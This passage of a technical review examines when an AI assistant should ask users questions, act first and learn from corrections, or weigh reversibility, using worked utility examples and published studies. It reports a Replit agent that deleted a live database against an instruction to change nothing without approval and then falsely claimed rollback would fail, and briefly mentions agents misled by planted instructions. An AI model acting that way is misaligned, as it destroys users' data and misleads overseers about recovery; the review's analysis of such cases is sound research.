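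The method has two drawbacks in practice. A developer can't return a real person to the same moment and replay it without the question, so the training depends on simulated users. The test also doesn't penalize questions by default, so an assistant trained this way will interrupt a user for any predicted gain, however small, unless the developer adds a penalty.

### Where the estimates go wrong

A missing intent is the hardest error for the assistant to detect from its own calculation. If every intent on its list calls for archiving the files, the assistant calculates that no question has any value and archives them, even if the user wanted another team to have them. REVOIR can add intents after each reply, but it gets a reply only if it first finds a question worth asking.

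In the kitchen test, the way REVOIR represented the possible intents affected how many preferences it satisfied. The decision rule was the same in every version. In one version, each candidate intent was a complete profile of the user's tastes, and the belief covered six profiles. Without examples of other users' profiles, this version satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting. The version that tracked 16 preferences separately satisfied 49% to 52%. Sixteen yes-or-no preferences can combine in 65,536 ways, so six profiles are unlikely to include the right one. With examples of real profiles to imitate, the six-profile version satisfied 48% to 50%.

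Even when the list includes the right intents, their probabilities may be wrong. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. REVOIR's scores can also spread probability too evenly across intents. It instructs the model to give 10 to an intent that the conversation strongly supports and 5 to one it has no bearing on. If one intent gets 10 and four others get 5, the best-supported intent has a probability of only 33%, and the assistant may ask a question it doesn't need.

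Another error arises because the model produces a fresh probability estimate after each imagined answer. Under Bayes' rule, the possible later beliefs average out to the present one, but a language model's estimates need not. Suppose the assistant considers asking what colour the folder icon should be, and the model's probability of archiving rises from 0.7 to 0.8 after every imagined reply. Archiving then seems to be worth 4 + 6 × 0.8 = 8.8 instead of 8.2, so a useless question appears to gain 0.6. In the kitchen, REVOIR's results with fresh scoring differed by at most 3.4 percentage points from those of a version that carried the belief over from turn to turn, and the second version wasn't always better.

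Huang and colleagues tested a cruder, related method in which the model predicts its chance of success if it asks first and its chance if it acts immediately. This raised the score on travel planning from 27% to 49% but lowered the score in a game of twenty questions from 49% to 39%.

The model's scores for actions may also not reflect how much damage a mistake would do. REVOIR's scale for factual answers gives 10 to an answer that fully meets the user's intent, 5 to one that partly meets it and 0 to one that misses it. On that scale, archiving files the user wanted deleted might get 5, and deleting files the user wanted to keep would get 0. The assistant would then delete the files whenever it estimated less than a 33% chance that the user wanted them archived. With the payoffs in the table, it should delete them only when that chance is below 5.7%. REVOIR's framework allows a separate penalty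 for wrong actions, which could correct this, but the only penalty in one test was for words, and the only penalty in the other was a tiny fixed amount per question. Neither test included an irreversible mistake.

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues are also myopic, so neither would assign any value to asking the first of the two colleagues which train they want. CLEAT partly avoids this because its runs continue to the end of the task. If the assistant tends to ask the second colleague after hearing from the first, the measured value of the first question includes the benefit of both answers.

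None of the four teams tested its method on live users, who differ from simulated ones in ways that affect how much there is to gain from asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did test inattentive simulated users, which REVOIR does not account for. When the simulated user brushed off the question in 20% of replies, with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess," REVOIR still gave more correct answers than the other methods tested. As the researchers raised the share of such replies in steps to 90%, the prompted versions got visibly worse, while REVOIR and its information-gain variant did not.

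The same team had people read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, mostly on answers that both accepted. They would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected.

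## Acting first and learning from the user's correction

A user who finds the old files archived can write back, "No, I wanted them deleted", and the assistant then knows as much as if it had asked. Learning this way can take less of users' time than asking every user a question, because only dissatisfied users need to reply. It depends on those users writing back and on the first attempt doing little harm.

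### Trials, guesses, drafts and previews

A trial action is one that the assistant takes at least partly to see how the user responds. It differs from a guess in the reason for taking it. Suppose that asking about the shared folder lowers utility by 2, to 8. Archiving has a utility of 8.2 even if the user never responds, so an assistant that archives is guessing. If asking lowers utility by only 1, to 9, archiving can be the better choice only because the user may correct the assistant. Archiving is then a trial, even though the assistant moves the same files to the same place.

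Drafts and previews have no effect until the user approves them. A draft is work the user can still change, such as an unsent email, and a preview shows what an action would do, such as a list of the files the assistant would move. Like a question, both delay the work until the user has looked at them. A trial takes effect immediately, so a satisfied user doesn't need to do anything more.

Some robots choose actions for what they will reveal about a person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot helps a person cook without knowing which dish they have in mind. Pancakes and muffins both begin with batter, so watching someone mix it reveals little. The robot chooses steps that get the person sooner to a point where the recipes differ, and it weighs the value of learning the goal against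 progress on the meal. It identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than rival methods. Ghose and colleagues warn that a robot that only maximises information gain takes many wrong actions.

### The information value of an action

REVOIR can also estimate the value of acting and then hearing a correction. For a belief b, the value of acting is

V_act(b) = R(b) + E[R(b′) − C].

Here R(b) is the expected reward of the first attempt, b′ is the belief after a correction, R(b′) is the expected reward of acting again, and C is the burden of the correction on the user. E is the average over the user's possible intents and responses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the expected value of R(b′) the action's value of information. The second term is zero if the user accepts the first attempt, because the conversation ends there. If the user rejects it, the first attempt yields no reward,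 because only the final result counts.

Suppose that the assistant archives the files at once. A user who wanted them deleted says so with probability q, and correcting the assistant lowers utility by 2. The two terms are then

- first attempt: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (1 − q) × 4 = 8.2 − 1.2q
- second attempt: 0.3 × q × (10 − 2) = 2.4q

and their sum is 8.2 + 1.2q. Asking first, at a cost of 1, is worth 9. Acting first is therefore better only if q is above 0.8/1.2, or two thirds.

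If 90% of dissatisfied users speak up, acting first is worth 9.28. If only 57% do, it is worth 8.88, and the assistant should ask instead. The 57% figure is realistic for some tasks, since people left the correcting fact out of 43% of their replies to a wrong plan in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). In those replies, people still rejected the plan or hinted at a problem. That would be enough in the shared folder, because deletion is the only alternative to archiving. If the assistant could also hand the files to another team, a "no" alone wouldn't tell it whether to do that or delete them.

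The break-even point depends heavily on how sure the assistant already is. If it is 80% sure that the user wants archiving, acting first is better once a quarter of dissatisfied users speak up. If it is 60% sure, 87.5% of them must speak up, and if it is only 50% sure, acting first is never better than asking. Correcting the assistant is twice as burdensome for the user here as answering a question, so relying on corrections makes sense only when few users will need to make one.

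### Whether users notice and speak up

The calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake. That is doubtful with the shared folder, which looks equally empty whether the assistant has archived the files or deleted them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents involving AI agents, and finds that 114 of 152 undetected errors by less autonomous agents were in output that looked the same as a correct result. One coding agent wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked and blocked everyone else. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw.

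Even attentive experts miss many of an agent's errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that the human member of a research team detected 12% of the AI agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. The agents caught many errors themselves, which left fewer for the person to find. The person often spotted problems that needed scientific judgement or showed up in plots, such as measurements drifting towards the wrong crystal structure.

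An assistant can raise q by telling the user what it did and what else it considered: "I archived the files. Tell me if you wanted them deleted." Agents don't reliably volunteer such information. *SecondChance* (2026) looked at runs in which agents failed to recover from an error. On one test, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about the error in 74% of the runs where it had no plan for fixing it, but no other model did so in more than 6% of such runs. Those agents had made a mistake in carrying out the task. An assistant that has misjudged the user's intent may not know anything is wrong, but it can still report which action it chose.

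Such a report takes time to read, even for satisfied users. If reading it lowers utility by 0.2, the break-even value of q rises from 67% to 83%. If reading it lowers utility by 0.4, acting first can't beat asking even if every dissatisfied user speaks up.

The first attempt must also do little harm before the user corrects it. Archiving files that the user wanted deleted is a mild mistake, and the calculation assumes that a correction repairs it completely. If the user notices a day late and the delay loses another 2, acting first is worth at most 8.8, less than asking. Deleting the files as a trial would be far worse, because if the user wanted them archived, even an immediate objection would come too late to save them.

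Corrections can be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot during its training and took over when they thought it necessary. Depending on the person and task, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Written corrections are probably more reliable, because typing "delete them" is easier than operating a robot remotely. But "no, get rid of them" is as ambiguous after the assistant has archived the files as it is in reply to a question, and misreading it could cause the same loss of 100.

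### REVOIR with users who can correct it

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested what happens to questions when corrections become possible. They used the ambiguous factual questions again, but the simulated user could now reject an answer and add a sentence explaining what they had meant, without revealing the correct answer. The assistant could then ask another question or answer again. These are the average numbers per conversation with the small model Llama-3.1-8B:

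| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
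| Confidence threshold | 3.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 11.9 |

REVOIR was the only method that made fewer total demands on the user once corrections were possible. The total fell at six of the seven word budgets and rose slightly at the smallest. Its answers also improved a little, from 0.54–0.55 to 0.56–0.57 on the scale from 0 to 1. Every other method needed more messages from the user than before. A confidence threshold can't account for corrections, because it depends only on how sure the assistant is.

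The setting favoured acting first. The simulated user read every answer and objected whenever it missed their meaning, so q was close to 1. A short correction fit within the word budget and carried no penalty. A wrong answer about a film also does no damage.

REVOIR also estimates the chance of a correction crudely, as 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent. This assumes that every dissatisfied user speaks up, and in the shared folder it gives a chance of 0.3. The program then adds the value of a second attempt to the average score of the first, without removing the points for attempts that the user would reject. With the folder's payoffs it would calculate 8.2 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 10.6, more than the best possible result of 10. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues justify leaving those points in by arguing that a rejected answer scores close to zero anyway. That is reasonable for a wrong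 fact but not for a partial success like archiving, where the shortcut would make REVOIR act when it should ask.

People may also object less often than the simulated user did, since human readers would have accepted more than half of the answers it rejected. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, in six of the cases where the simulated user was stricter, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user would probably have accepted such an answer and left with the wrong information.

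### Dividing moves between asking and acting

Unlike REVOIR's test, which had no human players, *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compares people and language models in a version of Battleship. A player has to find ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares, and on each turn can either shoot at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the whole board. A game allows up to 40 shots and 15 questions. A shot resembles a trial action because it may hit a ship and also reveals what is on the square.

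The team recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had language models play the same boards. They also wrote a program that keeps a large sample of the boards consistent with everything seen so far. It can choose the square most likely to contain a ship, pick the most informative of the model's suggested questions, and decide when to ask. For that decision, it asks if

0.95 × (best chance of a hit after the answer) > best chance of a hit now.

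The factor of 0.95 slightly favours shooting now. Suppose the best square has a 40% chance of a hit, and an answer would raise that to 50% on average. The program asks, because 0.95 × 50% is 47.5%, which is more than 40%. This rule covers only one turn ahead and leaves out the value of what a miss would reveal. REVOIR's formula for acting would include that value.

The score below, from 0 to 1, combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found:

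| Player | Questions | Shots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 28.3 | 0.615 |
| Program that only shoots | 0 | 28.8 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 36.6 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, program chooses shots | 12.0 | 22.4 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o, program chooses shots, questions and when to ask | 15.0 | 20.1 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 22.8 | 0.716 |

A program that asked no questions did as well as people who asked eight, because it inferred much more from each hit and miss than a person can. Even so, pairs of people who asked more questions tended to score higher, and the program did better when it also had answers.

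Asking questions helped only the players who could use the answers. GPT-4o asked 14 questions and still did much worse than the program that asked none. Its score rose only from 0.450 to 0.471 when the program picked better questions for it, but rose to 0.727 when the program chose the shots. People and GPT-5 asked several questions early and saved some for later, when they had learned from hits and misses what they still needed to know. Weaker models tended to use up their questions at the start.

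Trial and error is easier in Battleship than in most work an assistant does. The player always learns whether a shot hit or missed, so no mistake goes unnoticed. A miss uses up one shot but does no other harm, and the player can ask up to 15 questions without penalty. The results therefore show how much a player can learn by acting when feedback is certain, but not how much an assistant should rely on a busy user for corrections.

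### What silence shows

If the user says nothing after the assistant archives the files, the assistant can update its belief by Bayes' rule. Assume that a satisfied user always stays silent and that a dissatisfied one does so with probability 1 − q. The probability that the user wanted archiving becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − q)).

If the user doesn't complain, the probability that they wanted archiving rises from 70% to 96% if q, the probability that they would complain about unwanted archiving, is 0.9, and to 84% if q is 0.57. If the user never reads the assistant's messages, q is 0 and the probability stays at 70%. An assistant that wrongly assumed a q of 0.9 for such a user would be more than 99.9% sure after three similar requests with no complaint that the user always wants archiving, although it had learned nothing.

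The right value of q differs between users. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates websites. Some users stepped in often, but a "hands-off" group rarely did, so their silence is weak evidence that they approve. A "takeover" group stepped in late and then tended to finish the task themselves. An assistant that waited for a written correction from them might never get one, and could learn more by watching what they did next.

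Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, and agents with this ability received usefulness ratings 36.8% higher. They left the hands-off group out of the training data. The models predict when people do intervene, which is not always when they should, so for a user who overlooks mistakes, they would predict no objection to them.

Physical reactions can reveal more than silence does. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people's faces as they watched an agent perform a task badly. A neural network trained on these reactions could partly infer which events were better or worse for the task. This method works only when the person is watching, and a user who has asked an assistant to clear a folder has usually turned to something else.

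Users may also stay silent because a result is good enough. Suppose a user, if asked, would have said "archive everything except the drafts", but the assistant archives everything without asking. The user may let this stand because keeping the drafts out isn't worth the trouble of writing a correction. An assistant that takes this silence for approval will archive the drafts next time too.

The first attempt can also change what the user thinks of asking for. People adjust too little from the first value or proposal they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A user who sees a finished result may consider only small changes to it, whereas an open question would have let them describe what they wanted. Acting first is therefore riskier when many results would be acceptable than when the user has only two options, such as archiving or deleting.

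On the other hand, seeing an action can bring out wishes that a question would miss. Some of Guo and colleagues' participants mentioned their preferred brand of toothpaste only after they saw the agent going against it. To learn this by asking, the assistant would have had to think of the brand as something to ask about, and it can't ask about every such detail when there are dozens.

### Giving up reward now to learn for later

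A trial that isn't worthwhile for a single task may be worthwhile if the assistant will do similar tasks again. Suppose the user wants a weekly summary of the shared folder, and the usual layout scores 6. A new layout would score 10 if the user likes it and 2 if not, and there is a 30% chance that the user likes it. Its expected score is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so for a single summary the assistant should keep the usual layout.

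If the user's reaction shows whether they like the new layout, one trial lets the assistant use whichever layout they prefer from then on. Each later summary then has an expected score of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. The trial lowers the expected score by 1.6 in the first week and raises it by 1.2 in every later week, so it is worthwhile if at least two more summaries follow. If the user reacts only half the time and the assistant otherwise returns to the usual layout, the expected weekly gain falls to 0.6, and the trial is worthwhile only if at least three more summaries follow.

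Researchers study such choices as multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown odds and learns something about a machine's odds from each win or loss. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds a robot that helps a player who is still learning which machine is best. In each round, the player suggests a machine, the robot chooses which one to play, and only the player sees whether it pays out. The robot has to infer the results from the player's next suggestions.

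In one variant, the robot either plays a machine itself or lets the person play. After training, it tended to try the machines evenly at first so that the person could see how each one paid, then watch the person choose, and finally play the machine that the person seemed to prefer. The robot gave up winnings early on to teach the person what they liked, but only if its designers had told it that the person was still learning.

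Assuming that people already know what they want did harm in simulation. One type of simulated person usually picked the machine that had paid best so far. Over 50 rounds with four machines, a robot with the correct model of this person won about 2 more payouts than the person did alone, while a robot that assumed the person already knew the best machine won about 4 fewer, because it treated early experiments as settled preferences. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) studies risk-averse people and presents an assistant that corrects for this bias and improves the joint result.

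The simulated people who did best alone were not always the easiest to help. One stayed with a machine after a win and switched at random after a loss. Alone, this person kept leaving even the best machine. But the robot could tell from each choice whether the last round was a win or a loss, and with its help this person did nearly as well as the best unaided strategy. An assistant likewise learns more from a user who reacts clearly to each attempt than from one who has better judgement but says little.

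Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people with simple strategies, and in their experiments playing one machine never changed the others. In real use, a trial can change what the assistant can try next. The assistant can replace a layout the user dislikes by the following week, but if colleagues have come to rely on files in their new place, it can no longer test the old arrangement without disrupting their work.

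## When a trial action can be undone

Suppose the user also complains in the message about "all this junk" in the shared folder, so the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the files deleted. Permanent deletion then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, compared with 4.6 for archiving. Asking, which lowers utility by 1, has an expected utility of 9, so the assistant should ask.

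A recycle bin lets the assistant delete the files as a trial. Assume the user always objects to a mistaken deletion, objecting lowers utility by 2, and restoring the files fails 1% of the time. If the user wanted the files archived, utility is 8 in 99% of cases and −92 in the rest, which averages 7. Deleting into the bin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, which is higher than that of asking.

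The result depends heavily on whether the user notices the mistake. If users object only nine times in ten, and the bin empties itself before the others notice, a mistaken deletion averages 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−90) = −2.7. The trial is then worth 8.73, and the assistant should ask. The two options break even at an objection rate of about 93%, which is a lot to expect because people often overlook an agent's mistakes. If every user objected, restoring could fail up to 8% of the time before asking became the better choice.

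A bin that keeps files longer gives users more time to object. But a user who wanted the files gone because they were confidential is worse off for every day they stay in the bin.

### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before an action:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the whole of the earlier state.
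- The assistant already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log, for example, may record everything that changed and still give the assistant no way to put it back.

Compensation is weaker than restoration. A further action produces a state that the user accepts, with limited effort or expense, but that state still differs from the original. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to 1987 database research on "sagas", long jobs in which each step is paired with another that makes up for it if the job fails. An undo command may restore, compensate or do neither, depending on what has happened since the action.

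Suppose the assistant posts an announcement on a public page and deletes it when the user objects. The page is restored, but people who read the announcement still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any action meant to deliver content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Zhai and colleagues instead count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Which view is right depends on the content. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it revealed a colleague's salary.

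A cancelled order usually involves compensation. If the assistant orders a new hard disk and then cancels it, the seller may already have acted on the order and may keep a fee. If it cancels an order the user wanted, it can place a new one, but the price may be higher or the delivery later. The agents that cancelled a flight before looking for another seat had the same problem, because they could not restore the old booking in the airline's system.

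Undoing a change to a shared file is harder still, because a colleague may have edited the file after the assistant did. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, using four short text files. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from later ones.

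| Since the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague has edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague has edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

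Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, so a test that checked only for the original contents would have counted every case as a success. In the shared folder, a trial that is easy to undo in the morning may be impossible to undo cleanly by the afternoon if colleagues have been working on the files.

### Misjudging whether an action can be undone

The same researchers found similar gaps in widely used software. Git, which records successive versions of a project, has a command for undoing the latest one. The command normally restored everything the researchers measured. But if the user was partway through merging two versions, it lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had recorded a version after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

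In a database, deleting a table the agent had just created also deleted a row someone had since added. After the agent closed a browser tab, reopening it restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A rich-text editor came back empty in all three. These cases were chosen to test particular claims about recovery, and each was tried on only two samples, so the results show how undo commands can fail but not how often they do.

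An agent can also wrongly report that an action cannot be undone. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. According to The Stack, a trade publication, Replit's guide described rollback as covering database changes.

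If Lemkin had accepted the agent's account, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback systems and starting work on a planning-only mode. Asking Lemkin what he wanted would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent had already ignored his instruction to change nothing without approval.

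In the shared folder, an assistant that wrongly believes the bin doesn't work will ask the user, which is worth 9 instead of 9.7. An assistant that wrongly believes the bin works will in effect delete the files permanently. Even if every dissatisfied user objects, the expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−92) = −0.2. The assistant can reduce this risk by first putting a spare file in the bin and restoring it. This is also a trial, but it provides information about the software instead of the user.

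*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback system for agents that operate ordinary apps. Before a rollback, the system shows the user which steps it would restore and which effects it can't undo automatically. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents with the same language model but no restore function failed in all of their trials, three for one agent and five for the other. Six trials are too few for a reliable estimate, but two failures in six is far above the 8% failure rate that is the limit for the recycle-bin trial.

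### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose that every action an agent can take should carry a label stating how far anyone can undo it. They drafted labels for 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
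| R1, restorable | Meets all three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

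Of the 203 tools that change something, only 15% are labelled restorable in the draft, and 57% are labelled irreversible. The label can depend on how the agent uses the tool, and the system treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible. Developers can already mark their tools as "read-only" or "destructive", but they can't use those marks to show that an action can be compensated for. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks into the five classes, the result differed from the draft label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

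Most of the draft labels are unconfirmed. The researchers wrote them with help from AI, and only Sufi himself reviewed them, rating 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, and he put most of the others in a more severe class. He rated 30 of the 31 "restorable" tools as harder to undo than the draft did. The disagreement suggests that people will find it hard to apply the classes consistently. It doesn't prove the draft wrong, because part of it was about whether to count the chance that an outsider had seen the change.

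The evidence so far doesn't suggest that an assistant would ask for approval less often if it used labels like these to act alone whenever it could restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs by agents and counted how often a guard using their classes would have asked the user for approval. In the 1,209 runs that contained no attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. Saving a copy before the agent added to a file removed only one of the guard's requests. The guard asks about every class from R2 upwards, and few of the recorded actions qualified for R1. Users would therefore face about as many prompts as before, and be as likely to stop reading them.

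The guard did better against attacks. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 runs where planted instructions had misled the agent. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. It would have asked about the other 11 only because it treats visits to web pages as a possible way of leaking data. These counts don't measure whether a user would have refused.

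Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model can't solve this problem, because better planning can't unsend an email. Developers can offer more tools whose changes can be undone, and agents can leave irreversible steps until last. An assistant that books a trip can search, compare and draft the itinerary before it pays for anything, so the user loses little by correcting it along the way.

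If the user changes the request partway through, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new request and has no exact undo. It returns to just before that step and keeps all earlier work. In 1,008 test runs, the results were about as good as those from starting over, and the agent threw away about one-fifteenth as much finished work. The tests used simulated tools with correct labels, which a deployed assistant may not have.

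### The value of keeping options open

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop land that could not be restored afterwards. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits can favour development too much. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest. Loggers can postpone clearing the forest but cannot undo it. If people will know more by next year about what the forest is worth, leaving it standing until then has an additional benefit, called its option value.

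Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out for two periods. If K and D are the later payoffs of keeping and developing the land, then

option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]),

where E is the average over what people may learn. In the first term they choose after learning, and in the second they choose beforehand. This is the value of information again, for someone who has not yet committed to the irreversible choice. It is never negative, for the same reason that free information never lowers expected utility in Good's theorem.

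For the folder, let K be archiving and D be permanent deletion. Suppose the user will discuss the old projects with colleagues tomorrow, and the assistant will hear the decision without asking. If it leaves the files alone until then, it will take the right action and get a utility of 10. If it had to make a final choice today, it would archive them, with an expected utility of 4.6. The option value is the difference, 5.4, which is also the value of an answer from the user today. Asking lowers utility by 1, so waiting is better than asking if a day's delay lowers utility by less than that.

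The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay improves a decision only when further information can reduce the uncertainty, so waiting has no such value if the assistant won't learn anything in the meantime. A recycle bin helps because the assistant can clear the folder today and still restore the files later.

The results from 1974 apply to all-or-nothing choices, or to benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. An assistant may instead have to choose an amount, such as how many files to delete. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) discuss whether a decision-maker who expects to learn more should always commit to less in such cases. They argue that exceptions are rare and probably unimportant in practice, although earlier work had suggested they were common.

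A more serious objection is that waiting can be irreversible too. Sunstein notes that if a country delays drilling for oil by five years, it can't get those five years of supply back. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires investments that nobody can recover, but waiting to cut them allows warming that may be just as permanent. When acting and waiting both have irreversible effects, the assistant can't choose by reversibility alone and has to compare the losses from each.

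When booking a flight, an assistant often has to choose between committing the user's money and risking the fare while it waits for an answer. For example, someone else may buy the last cheap seat to London before the user says whether they mind a layover. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, the assistant can book at once, ask afterwards, and cancel if the user objects, provided they reply in time.

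Sunstein also argues that reversibility is a matter of degree, since people can reverse many changes if they pay enough. He adds that an irreversible loss may not be serious. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but hardly calls for special precautions. An assistant that asked before every irreversible action would have to ask before sending a one-line thank-you note. Waghmare and Sufi accept this point and say that their classes do not replace a judgement of how much harm an action could do.

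Option value may also matter less than the ordinary payoffs. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified some additional conservation, but properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world justified much more. In the folder example, the payoff of −90 for a mistaken deletion likewise affects the decision far more than exactly how long the bin keeps the files.

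### Which side effects to ask about

Even an assistant that knows what the user wants may cause side effects, which are changes the user didn't request. Archiving the files could break links in colleagues' documents, send everyone a notification or cut off an outside partner's access. Asking about each possible effect would wear the user out.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which side effects an agent should ask its user about. They describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Each feature is free (the agent may change it), locked (it may not) or unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, so it never changes a listed feature without permission.

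In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. Two slower routes each require moving a box, which might contain something fragile, and opening a door. The slowest goes around the boxes but still needs the door open. The room also contains another box and another door that the robot would have no reason to touch, whatever the user allowed.

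The robot finds the features worth asking about as follows:

1. It plans as if the user allowed every unknown change, and notes which features the best plan would alter. Here that is only the carpet.
2. It locks those features and plans again. With the carpet locked, the best plan moves the first box and opens the door, so it adds both to the list.
3. It repeats this for different combinations of locked features until the list stops growing.

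The final list contains the carpet, two boxes and one door. The search can still take a long time, because the number of combinations doubles with every feature on the list. Here, the method could skip 11 of the 16 combinations because an earlier plan already covered them.

The user may not want to answer even four questions, so the robot can ask about at most k features in a single message. It has no probabilities for the answers and uses minimax regret instead. For a query Q, the maximum regret is

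MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where C is the set of changes the user would really allow, Q′ is any other query about k features, and u is the value of the best permitted plan after the answers. The maximum is over every Q′ and C. The robot picks the query whose maximum regret is smallest. This rules out asking about the two boxes without the door, since permission to move a box is useless if the robot can't open the door behind it.

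The team tested the method on 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each. It found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler method that added one plan's features at a time did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. When the robot could ask about almost every relevant carpet, even random choices among them worked well. Careful selection helped most when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

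The method needs a complete model of the world, including every effect of every action, which a deployed assistant rarely has. If the assistant doesn't know that archiving breaks links, then "links" is not on its list of features, and the rule of leaving unknown features alone doesn't protect them.

Sometimes every plan needs at least one unknown change, so the robot can't start without asking. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers this case. Its robot tries to ask as few questions as possible on average before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

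An assistant has less reason to ask about a side effect it can undo. Zhang and colleagues also considered doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them before it finishes. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth very little, and under their method the robot asked about the carpet instead. Similarly, an assistant that has to unlock the shared folder to move the files can lock it again afterwards, and ask instead about the links it can't repair.

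## Assistance as a game in which the user also teaches

Users choose what to tell an assistant based on how they expect it to act. Someone who knows that an assistant usually archives old files will write "permanently delete" if they want the files gone. A value-of-information calculation for a single decision-maker leaves this planning out, because it treats the user's behaviour as a fixed source of evidence. When a robot asks which carpets it may dirty, for instance, the robot does all the planning and the user only answers.

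### One reward function for two players

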